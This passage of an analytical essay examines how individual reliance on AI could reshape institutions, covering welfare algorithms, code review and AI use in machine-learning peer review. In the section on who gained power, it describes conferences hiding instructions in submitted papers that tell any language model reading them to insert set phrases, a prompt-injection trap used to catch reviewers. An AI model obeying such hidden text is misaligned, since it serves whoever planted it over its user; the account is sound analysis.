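It is also unclear whether MiDAS ever moved from support to control. Michigan built it to find fraud, and the accusations began in the year of its launch, so the apparent shift may only be the difference between what officials promised and what the system did from the start. The study says MiDAS came out of the pandemic, but the pandemic began more than six years after the launch. Mistakes like these are a reason to check the court and audit records before relying on the study's details.

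Even so, people who had been wrongly accused waited years for a remedy and needed the courts to get it. The changes also didn't restore the earlier arrangement. According to Dedyaev, the law now limits how far the system can determine people's rights, but fraud detection continues and people still bear some of the burden of its errors.

### Three systems that did not move towards control

Los Angeles County started its homelessness programme in 2021. A model uses data from several agencies to find people who may soon lose their homes, and staff then offer them help. Nobody loses a benefit because of a high score, so a false alarm means the county helps someone who didn't need it. In four years none of the six features moved towards control, even though homelessness kept rising and the state was under pressure over the $24 billion it had spent on it. The county has also submitted the programme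 to an independent experiment, but the main results aren't out yet, and Dedyaev marks the related ratings as preliminary. People the model misses may become homeless without ever learning that a score affected them, and the study's measure of false alarms doesn't count them.

In Allegheny County, people make the decisions with the tool's score as an aid, and published figures show how often they override it. Over nine years the tool went through two rounds of commissioned evaluation, an outside academic audit, a national press investigation and federal scrutiny over civil rights, and none of the six features changed. Dedyaev takes this as evidence that early human judgment can keep a system from moving towards control. But families still could not appeal the score, and the same people bore the consequences of its errors. The county therefore avoided a shift that might have needed reversing,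 but its experience doesn't show that such a shift would have been easy to reverse.

Washington State's programme supports young people as they leave foster care. Its designers wrote down in advance which kind of error they were willing to accept. The legislature then strengthened the programme's supportive purpose through ordinary legislation in 2018 and 2022, without a long court case, and the second law added money. This is good evidence that lawmakers can easily reinforce an arrangement that already works as they want. It doesn't show that they can easily return a programme from control to support, because this one hadn't shifted towards control.

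Dedyaev thinks the decisive difference is who pays for false alarms. In Los Angeles the county pays, whereas in Michigan the accused had to repay benefits and pay penalties. This is plausible, since an agency that pays for its own mistakes has a reason to correct them. But the Los Angeles programme also offers help, while Michigan's system looked for fraud. A programme that offers help has few penalties to impose, so its purpose could explain both who pays and why it didn't become more punitive. A better comparison would be between two fraud systems that differed only in who paid for false accusations.

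Agencies or legislatures introduced the systems in all six cases. We can therefore use the cases to study lock-in, but not to test whether many individuals' dependence on AI changes an institution. Reversal would also work differently if the change had begun with individuals. If judges had taken up chatbots on their own, there would be no contract to cancel or statute to repeal. The court would have to change the habits of hundreds of judges, some of whom might no longer be able to write a judgment unaided.

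### Costly reversal and permanent loss

Liebowitz and Margolis point out that extinct turtles won't reappear when shells become useful again, but people who give up large car engines can go back to them. Most institutional changes can also be reversed. Parliament can restore a repealed rule, and staff can relearn a procedure from old guidance and case files. But some losses are permanent. If an office has deleted the records that would show whom it wrongly refused, it can't find all of those people, even after a later reform.

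Skills can move from one category to the other quite suddenly. Suppose four caseworkers in an office of 40 can still decide claims unaided. If each can train three colleagues a year, who can then train others, all 40 will have the skill within two years. If only one skilled caseworker remains, it takes three years. If none remains, the office can't begin without outside help. Losing three of the last four experts adds only a year to the recovery time, so a rise in that time may give little warning that the office will soon be unable to recover by itself.

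Even then, the loss isn't permanent if another office or a retired caseworker can supply the training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a civilisation can recover without recreating its past. Likewise, an office has recovered if it finds a new way to decide claims soundly without the system, even if it never brings back its old forms.

### Keeping a change reversible

Dedyaev's cases suggest several precautions, although six cases can't show how well each one works. An agency can keep paying a claimant until an appeal is decided, so that it bears some of the cost of a wrong refusal. Caseworkers can form their own view before they see the system's score. An outside evaluator can have the power to suspend the system, which New York's auditor lacked. Lawmakers can write the programme's purpose into law without making anyone's entitlement depend on a particular system. Laws can preserve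 supportive or restrictive arrangements. They strengthened support in Washington and tied people more closely to assigned health plans in Illinois.

Other precautions address what makes the change hard to reverse. A contract can let the office leave at short notice and take its records in a usable format. The office can also work without the system for a week each year, which would reveal missing skills and files before an emergency.

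Having caseworkers decide a tenth of claims by hand would add about £30,000 a year, at the earlier prices of £200,000 a year for the AI system and £500,000 for deciding every claim by hand. If that kept enough skill in the office to cut the cost of a full reversal from £600,000 to £300,000, it would be worth paying for if the chance of needing a reversal in any year were above 10%. The true threshold is probably lower, because keeping those skills also limits how far the supplier can raise its price.

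## Ruling out other explanations

An assessor might find that wrong decisions have become more common since an office bought its AI system, and that most caseworkers can no longer work without it. Both findings could be true without the dependence having caused the errors. Managers may have changed the procedure before anyone lost a skill, or staff cuts may have caused both the errors and the reliance on AI. The system may have handled too few claims to matter. The errors may also have risen because parliament dropped a rule that a second officer must check each refusal. Paying caseworkers to decide a tenth of claims by hand to maintain their skills makes sense only if lost skill contributed to the errors.

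### Two offices, before and after

Suppose two benefits offices recheck a sample of their decisions every two years, and both introduce the same AI system just after the 2024 check. The figures in the table are invented.

| Office | Wrong decisions, 2022 | Wrong decisions, 2024 | Wrong decisions, 2026 | Staff dependent on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 5% | 7% | 12% | 60% |
| Southern | 5% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

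The northern office's error rate rose from 7% to 12%, but AI dependence may not explain all five points. The southern office's rate rose by three points with a third as many dependent staff, perhaps because a new benefits law made claims harder to decide. Subtracting those three points leaves two. The northern office's error rate was also rising faster before the AI arrived, by two points between 2022 and 2024 compared with one in the southern office. If that difference had continued, it would account for another point, leaving one.

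The remaining percentage point is the difference between the northern office, where 60% of staff are dependent, and the southern one, where 20% are. If errors rise in proportion to the share of dependent staff, dependence added about 1.5 points to the error rate in the northern office and 0.5 in the southern one. Attributing the whole gap between the offices to dependence would overstate its effect more than threefold.

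Even the 1.5 points are uncertain. If each check covered 500 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the one-point difference would run from about −7 to +9 points. Rechecking 31,000 decisions each time would narrow it to between zero and two points. But the assessor can't rule out an event that affected only one office, such as the departure of a good manager, by rechecking more decisions. That requires more offices and other kinds of evidence.

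### What each explanation predicts

The table compares aggregation with four rival explanations.

| Explanation | When the change begins | Offices with more dependent staff | If managers withdraw the AI | Documents to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual dependence adds up | After staff become dependent, at different times in different offices | Change more | These offices do worst, and recover as staff relearn the work | Usage records that predate any official policy |
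| Decision from above | On the date of an order or purchase, often before skills could fade | Change no more than others under the same order | Staff soon return to the old procedure, if they still have the skills | A dated order, contract or settings change |
| Earlier decline | Before the AI arrives | Change more, but had already lost more staff or money | The problem remains or gets worse | Budgets and vacancy records |
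| Slow diffusion | Before AI handles much of the work | Hardly differ from others | Little happens | Logs that show how many decisions involved AI |
| Institutional buffering | When somebody relaxes a protective rule | Change no more while the rule holds | Work continues, because the required staff still do it | Staffing laws and union agreements |

Withdrawing the AI shows what sustains a change now, which may not be what started it. For example, managers may have imposed a system in 2024 that the office could no longer do without by 2026. The result also needs careful interpretation if everyone at the institution was making the same mistakes. If those mistakes stop as soon as the system is off, the cause was correlated reliance, and the staff may have kept their skills.

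Documents can mislead too. A court might publish an AI policy after half its clerks have started using chatbots, and the policy would then look like the cause of a practice it only approved.

### Decisions from above

On this view, managers or ministers impose AI, and staff become dependent because they no longer get to do the work themselves. This fits the American welfare systems described earlier, which agencies or legislatures introduced. Businesses can also force staff to use AI, as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did when it dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

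*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with a gentler mandate. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, when the company roughly reached the target.

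Output rose by only about 10% soon after June 2025, when it should have jumped if the order alone had changed how people worked. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average increase after adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

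The gain therefore followed individual use more closely than the announcement, but that use wasn't necessarily voluntary. Some developers had started before the mandate, while most started after it prompted wider adoption. The mandate reached everyone on the same day, so He and colleagues can't isolate its effect. They also don't compare the two groups, and a simple comparison would be misleading because the early adopters had produced far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI.

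The company's clearest institutional change was in code review. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end.

The change in code review looks more like overload than lost skill. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Late in the period, management also decided to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Individual use of AI did add up to a changed practice, with help from managers at the start and end of the period, but the study didn't test whether anyone had become dependent on it. The company could check for lost skill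 by giving some reviewers their old workload for a month. If they commented on as large a share of pull requests as they used to, they have probably kept the skill.

### Institutions that were already declining

Others think institutions were losing capacity before AI arrived and that AI filled the gap. Horwitz makes a version of this argument about falling respect for institutional roles. The argument is easier to test when the decline is in money or staff.

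An office with 40 caseworkers and 800 claims a day might lose ten caseworkers before it buys an AI system. In an eight-hour day, each claim would then get 18 minutes of a caseworker's time instead of 24. Errors would rise, and the remaining staff would turn to AI because they couldn't keep up. If this happened in many offices, those with the most dependent staff would also make the most errors, even if dependence caused none of them and the AI prevented some.

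The best test would be to hire ten caseworkers again and keep using the AI. If errors return to their old level, the staff shortage was the main cause. An assessor who can't arrange this can compare offices that lost the same share of their staff but differ in how much they use AI.

The people an institution serves may also have changed. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Chatbots arrived too late to explain much of that rise. A court that receives more confused filings today shouldn't assume that AI has made people worse at reading and writing.

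Earlier decline can also increase dependence on AI, because an office that has lost its experienced caseworkers has fewer people to train the rest. If dependence grew fastest in the offices that had already cut the most staff, both explanations are probably partly right, and restoring the budget may do more good than restricting the AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can transform institutions quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite the enormous effects of both. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies build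 products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so better models don't remove the delay. The last stage is especially uncertain because it often needs many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has its effects when somebody deploys it, which gives people and organisations many chances to shape the result. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

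Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to this position as the models have improved. In May 2026, they restated the argument about speed limits in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that AI's largest effects would take decades, not months or years.

If they are right, an assessor who blames AI dependence for a recent change in a court or agency is probably doing so too early. The US Census Bureau's survey of firms gives this view some support. About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that pace, it would take until 2031 for half of firms to use it.

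Individuals have adopted AI faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or in their personal lives by May 2026. Use at work was near 50% and rising in two surveys, but falling in a third. Only about a quarter of users said they used it every day.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the Census figures, which count a bakery with five employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each. But some of the gap may come from employees who use AI that their employer never adopted. This weakens slow diffusion as an alternative explanation to aggregation, because a judge can start consulting a chatbot without waiting for the court to buy one. Organisations can also change some practices quickly. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review overtook human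 review within months of the mandate, although doubling output took much longer. However, that company had unusually generous AI budgets, which most courts and agencies lack.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case when they warn against treating access to AI as evidence of serious use. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but their uses included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are now two years old.

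Researchers can use usage logs to set an upper limit on AI's direct effect. If 40% of caseworkers use AI, each on a tenth of their claims, AI is used on about 4% of all claims. Suppose the refusal rate has risen from 20% to 30%. Even if AI had turned every claim it was used on from an approval into a refusal, at least six of the ten percentage points would have another cause. The limit doesn't cover indirect effects, such as managers tightening the rules because they expect claimants to use AI.

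### Rules that protect people's roles

An institution can also have many staff who depend on AI and change very little, because its rules keep people in their roles. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) models this institutional buffering in US federal agencies. In the model, an agency's director wants a larger organisation and better services, while politicians weigh better services against the cost and against opposition from groups such as unions. Job protections set a minimum number of staff, pay scales prevent the agency from adjusting wages freely, and procurement rules limit how much AI it can use. An agency with more routine staff than the minimum replaces some of them with AI. Once it reaches the minimum, it can use more AI only to support its experts.

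Pieroni and Rossello Roig compare the model with federal employment records from 2019 to 2024, and score each agency on how exposed its mix of jobs is to AI. When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation, the share of routine staff fell by about 1.4 percentage points and the share of experts rose by about 1.5. They interpret this as staff moving between kinds of work instead of losing their jobs to AI.

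But each occupation's exposure score is fixed, so an agency's score can change only when its mix of staff does. If an agency with 50 clerks who each score 0.5 and 50 analysts who each score 1 replaces ten retiring clerks with analysts, its average exposure rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and its share of routine staff falls by ten points, even if nobody there has ever used AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge that they measure exposure, not use, and claim no causal effect. They argue that drawing the scores and the job categories from separate sources limits the overlap between the two measures, but an agency's average exposure and its share of routine staff still both change when the same people leave or arrive.

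The regressions also include no measure of how strict each agency's rules are, so they don't test whether stricter rules reduce the effect of AI. And because the data end in 2024, just before the DOGE job cuts, they can't show how well the protections work against a government that wants to remove staff. Buffering is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

An assessor could test the effect of dependence more directly where a rule changes. Suppose a law requires a second officer to decide every refusal independently, and the rate of wrong refusals stays at 3% for years while caseworkers lose their skills. Parliament then drops the requirement, and the rate rises to 9% in offices with many dependent caseworkers but only to 5% in similar offices with few. The repeal raised the rate in both groups, but dependence made the increase larger. Someone who had assessed the offices a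 year earlier would have found the same rate in both groups and might have concluded that dependence was harmless.

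## A worked assessment: peer review and scientific publishing

Peer review is a good institution to apply all seven questions to because researchers mostly took up AI individually, often before any rule allowed it, and some conferences publish their reviews. The best evidence comes from machine learning, where conferences review full papers and often count for as much as journals. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS. Their reviewers probably use AI more than historians or surgeons do, so the verdicts below may not hold in other fields.

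### The function at stake

At these conferences, several experts review each paper, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of this work and that almost nobody gets paid for it. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 papers and accepted about 27% of them.

We can be highly confident that peer review exists largely to supply the unpaid expert judgment used to decide what gets published, and that is the function we assess here. Reviews also help authors improve their papers and teach reviewers about their own field.

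That judgment was unreliable long before reviewers used chatbots. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. An assessor should compare AI-assisted review with this record of human review rather than with perfect review.

### Widespread use, unproven dependence

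In November 2025, the detection company Pangram reported that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that over half involved some use of AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that when the detector was run on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, the detector would wrongly flag only about eight of the roughly 76,000 ICLR 2026 reviews, and it flagged 15,899.

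But ChatGPT hadn't been released in early 2022, so this check can't show how the detector classifies a review when the reviewer formed her own view and had AI write up her notes. Other researchers have found that detectors often class such reviews as AI-written. Pangram also sells the detector, and ends its report by urging conferences to use AI detection. ICLR's organisers were more cautious. They ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-generated, and left the chairs to judge their quality. The 21% seems best read as a rough estimate of the share of reviews that AI worded, and the share in which AI also made the judgment is probably smaller.

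A randomised trial at ICML 2026, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence. It compared a complete ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use.

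Many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey of the whole conference, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported a use their policy prohibited, such as having the model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Pangram's detector classed as human-written only 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% of the reviews by those assigned to limited use.

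These figures measure use. The ban came closest to taking AI away from reviewers, and it made little difference. When reviewers from both groups judged the same paper, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Both groups were equally confident, and area chairs rated their reviews about equally good. This suggests that many reviewers can still do the job without AI.

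The result is weaker than it looks, because the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points. The trial can't rule out a difference of 0.07 points in the average score. If the ban affected scores only through those 13% of reviews, a difference that size would mean about half a point in each of them, which is enough to decide a borderline paper.

We can therefore be highly confident that reviewers use AI widely, but we have little basis for saying how many depend on it. Organisers could find out by asking a sample of reviewers to assess papers with planted errors, under supervision and without AI. They would need a comparison group from the start, because reviewers may miss such errors whether or not they depend on AI. In an earlier experiment at another machine learning conference, cited by Kim, Deng and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted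 flaw.

### From easier writing to overloaded reviewers

The most likely path from individual use to institutional change starts with authors. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with AI, and compared these authors with similar ones who hadn't. After authors began using AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law).

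The true effect may be smaller. An author can count as an adopter only once she submits a paper, so the estimated date of adoption is more likely to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown causation. But their data end before much more capable models arrived.

AI also made good prose a weaker sign of good research, as it did with job applications. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. They conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. Reviewers may also dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot, which would partly explain the lower scores.

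Papers that report no new results are probably the easiest to produce this way. NeurIPS found that the detector flagged every section in 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. This suggests substantial use of AI throughout those papers, though AI may not have written every word.

More papers mean more reviews, and reviewers have to read each paper more closely when they can no longer judge from its prose how careful the work was. ICML's main track needed 90,822 reviews from 17,310 people, about five each. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline AI use often blamed workload and time pressure, though many were also unsure where the limits were. Overload seems to explain more than lost skill does, as at the software company whose code reviewers had twice as many changes to check.

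The reviews could then share errors. If AI wrote 21% of the ICLR reviews and these were spread at random, about a fifth of papers with four reviews had at least two written by AI. An area chair might take these for independent opinions even if both came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT accounted for just over half of the tools that ICML reviewers named. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI-written reviews agree with each other more than human ones do.

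The ICML trial doesn't settle this either, because similar acceptance rates don't show that the conference accepted the right papers. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the AI ban and 26.5% of those it hadn't. Even if AI had made every decision random, with about a 27% chance of acceptance, the rates would still have matched. Organisers could repeat the two-committee experiment with AI allowed in one pair of committees and banned in another, and see which pair disagreed more.

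The evidence moderately supports the idea that overload leads reviewers to rely on AI, mostly because reviewers give workload as a reason. It would be stronger if a conference randomly assigned some reviewers two papers and others five, and the busier group relied more on AI.

### Has research become narrower?

The best-known evidence that individual gains can harm science as a whole comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. The researchers trained a language model to find papers that use AI methods among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

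To measure focus, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how widely samples of papers were spread. AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. The researchers suggest that AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data, which are often already popular.

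This is only weak evidence that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers doesn't shrink the range that the others cover. Science would narrow if AI papers replaced more varied ones, but the comparison doesn't show that they did. AI papers may also look alike partly because they describe similar methods. Comparing them with papers that share another technique, such as X-ray crystallography, would help show whether AI is unusual.

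Most of the papers also used older methods such as image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite tendency with chatbots. After researchers began writing with AI, they became 12% more likely to cite books, and they cited more recent work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also links AI adoption to more novel research, though the link depends on how researchers use it. I have low confidence in any claim that AI has narrowed science.

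### Can AI make reviews better?

An institution can change without getting worse. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback from an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system flagged vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions the paper already answered. Only the reviewer and the organisers could see the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

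Of the reviewers who received AI feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. But those cases came only from reviewers who had followed most of the advice, and the revisions were usually longer. An earlier experiment found that people rate a review more highly when someone pads it with useless text. The feedback had no clear effect on acceptance rates, which were 32.3% with it and 30.8% without. The trial is good evidence that AI can make some reviews more specific while leaving the judgment to people, but not that it leads to better decisions.

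The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further for its 2026 conference and gave each of 22,977 papers a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, especially finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI made more technical errors of its own and focused too much on minor points. Participation was voluntary, and the AI reviews gave no score or recommendation. Authors may have liked the AI reviews partly because they couldn't get a paper rejected, which would fit the finding that authors preferred them more strongly than committee members did.

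### Who gained power

Organisers have gained some power over reviewers. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent out, telling any language model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. It caught 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and were also authors, and rejected 497 of their papers. Organisers can penalise reviewers this way because authors need the conference to publish their work. But the method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, and some survey respondents already considered it obsolete.

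Reviewers have leverage too, because growing conferences need more of them. The signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. Such refusals could pressure journals, which rely on volunteers. Refusing is riskier at a conference that requires authors to review, since it may endanger the reviewer's own paper.

Authors who find English hardest to write seem to have gained most. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that output rose by 43% to 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Editors could undo this gain if they rely more on an author's reputation because prose has become less informative.

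OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's AI reviews, and NeurIPS offers authors feedback from a Google tool that it keeps separate from reviewing. But AAAI's AI reviews cost less than $1 each, so the conference could have paid for them all itself for under $23,000. Several rival suppliers are also available, so no AI company seems to have much power over these conferences yet. That could change if organisers stopped recruiting enough people to manage without AI.

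The shift from reviewers to organisers deserves moderate confidence. It would be useful to know how often organisers overrule reviewers now compared with 2022.

### New rules around an old one

The table classifies the main rule changes of 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | arXiv stops accepting computer science surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them | Displacement |
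| Late 2025 | ICLR requires reviewers to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the result | Layering |
| Late 2025 | AAAI adds an AI review to the human ones | Layering |
| Early 2026 | ICML replaces its complete ban on AI with two policies | Displacement |
| March 2026 | ICML rejects papers by reviewers who broke the ban | Conversion |
| Mid-2026 | NeurIPS hides instructions in papers to catch reviewers who upload them to chatbots | Layering |
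| October 2026 | PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, expands its AI policy and expects people to write all reviews | Layering |
| 2027 conference | ICLR asks reviewers to record their own assessment before AI polishes it | Layering |

Journals have mostly added rules as well. *Nature* and *PNAS*, for example, let reviewers use AI to improve their language.

Two of these classifications are debatable. arXiv's written policy had never listed surveys and position papers among the types it accepted, but moderators used to let many of them in. The new requirement displaced that practice, not a written rule. It may also send more papers to reviewers who are already overloaded. Conferences normally reject papers without review when the papers themselves break the rules. ICML used this procedure to punish reviewers, so its rejections count as conversion, though someone could reasonably call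 them an ordinary penalty.

Some of the added rules have had side effects. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a NeurIPS reviewer who found the hidden instructions, assumed the authors had planted them and at first rejected the paper. Disclosure doesn't solve every problem either. Sansing's *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly.

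ICLR's rule for 2027 may be the most promising, because reviewers must provide evidence of their own judgment. They may not use AI to write the initial record, and a large mismatch between that record and the final review can lead to penalties. A reviewer could still copy out a chatbot's opinion by hand, but the rule would make cheating somewhat less convenient.

Meanwhile, conferences have kept the oldest rule, which requires several people to judge each paper. They still count a review as a person's judgment even when AI may have written it, which makes this a case of drift. Mahoney and Thelen's grid also predicts drift here, since nobody can abolish peer review across thousands of journals and conferences, and reviewers have a lot of discretion because they work in private. The evidence for layering is strong, but we should be only moderately confident about drift because we don't know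 how many AI-written reviews still express the reviewer's own view.

### Could reviewers go back?

Conferences rewrite their rules every year, so the rules are easy to reverse. ICML moved from a complete ban to two policies between one conference and the next. A new ban would be much harder to enforce than to adopt, because reviewers work at home and can retype or paraphrase whatever a chatbot gives them.

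The extra time it takes to review without AI needn't be an obstacle. If AI saved an hour per review on half of ICML's main-track reviews, doing without it would take the average reviewer about 2.6 more hours. The growth in submissions is a bigger problem. ICML's submissions rose by 277% between 2023 and 2026, or about 56% a year. If they grew at that rate for two more years, ICML would need about 42,000 main-track reviewers to keep each reviewer's workload the same. Requiring authors to review makes it possible to recruit that many people, but a lot of them would be beginners.

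Limiting submissions, as the NIH did with grant applications, would reduce the load. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has introduced annual quotas for authors.

It is harder to say whether reviewers would still have the skill to review without AI. About 36% of the people who answered ICML's survey had not yet finished a doctorate, and many of them are learning to review while AI is available. Programmers who had AI write their code learned less about the code, so beginners who have AI assess papers might learn less about reviewing, but nobody has tested this. NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 that randomly assigns participants to review each paper without AI or with one of two kinds of AI help. It could show how well people review without AI now, but not what they would have learned if AI had not been available.

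Reversal looks feasible for now because most senior researchers learned to review before ChatGPT. Confidence in this judgment is only moderate, and it should fall with each new group of reviewers who learn with AI, unless someone tests how well they review without it.

### Growth that began before chatbots

*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay on ICML's hidden instructions, argues that conference reviewing had already become meaningless and that its demands naturally lead people to hand work to language models. The disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 and the growth in submissions each support part of this argument.

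ICML received 2,473 papers in 2018 and 6,538 in 2023, when the deadline fell two months after ChatGPT's release. Submissions grew by about 21% a year over that period. At the same rate, ICML would have received about 11,700 papers in 2026, but it received 24,661. The earlier trend therefore accounts for about 5,200, or 29%, of the 18,100 additional papers since 2023.

AI-assisted writing can't easily account for all the rest. If every author had become 36% more productive, as Kusumegi and colleagues estimate for adopters on arXiv, the total would have reached about 16,000, leaving some 8,700 papers unexplained. Newer models may have raised output further, and the estimate excludes the core areas of AI research. But many more people have taken up machine learning because the field has become important, and they would have submitted papers even if nobody used a chatbot to write. Submissions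 to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose by 112% over the same three years, much less than submissions to ICML.

Organisers are a less plausible cause of the change in reviewing. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 11% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models, before the conference introduced its own AI feedback. ICML reviewers also used AI under a policy that banned it. Individual use therefore came first, as the aggregation explanation predicts, but overload from earlier growth probably encouraged it. Confidence is high that growth contributed, but low for any exact share.

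### The completed assessment

| Question | Finding | Confidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which institution and function? | Unpaid expert judgment that decides what large machine learning conferences publish | High | Comparable records from journals and other fields |
| How dependent are the reviewers? | Many use AI, but few studies bear on whether they could manage without it | High for use, low for dependence | Supervised reviews without AI, using papers with planted errors |
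| By what path does it add up? | Easier writing adds to the number of papers, and overloaded reviewers turn to AI | Moderate | Randomly assigned workloads, and a measure of how often AI-written reviews share errors |
| Who gains power? | Organisers gain over reviewers, while AI companies have little power so far | Moderate | How often organisers overrule reviewers, before and after AI |
| What kind of change? | Layering of new rules, with drift in what a review represents | High for layering, moderate for drift | How many AI-written reviews express the reviewer's own judgment |
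| Can anyone undo it? | Rules are easy to change and most senior reviewers trained without AI, but bans are hard to enforce | Moderate | Tests of reviewers who learned with AI |
| What else could explain it? | Earlier growth accounts for about 29% of ICML's additional papers, and the field's popularity for an unknown part of the rest | High that growth contributed, low for its share | How many of the additional papers come from new authors |
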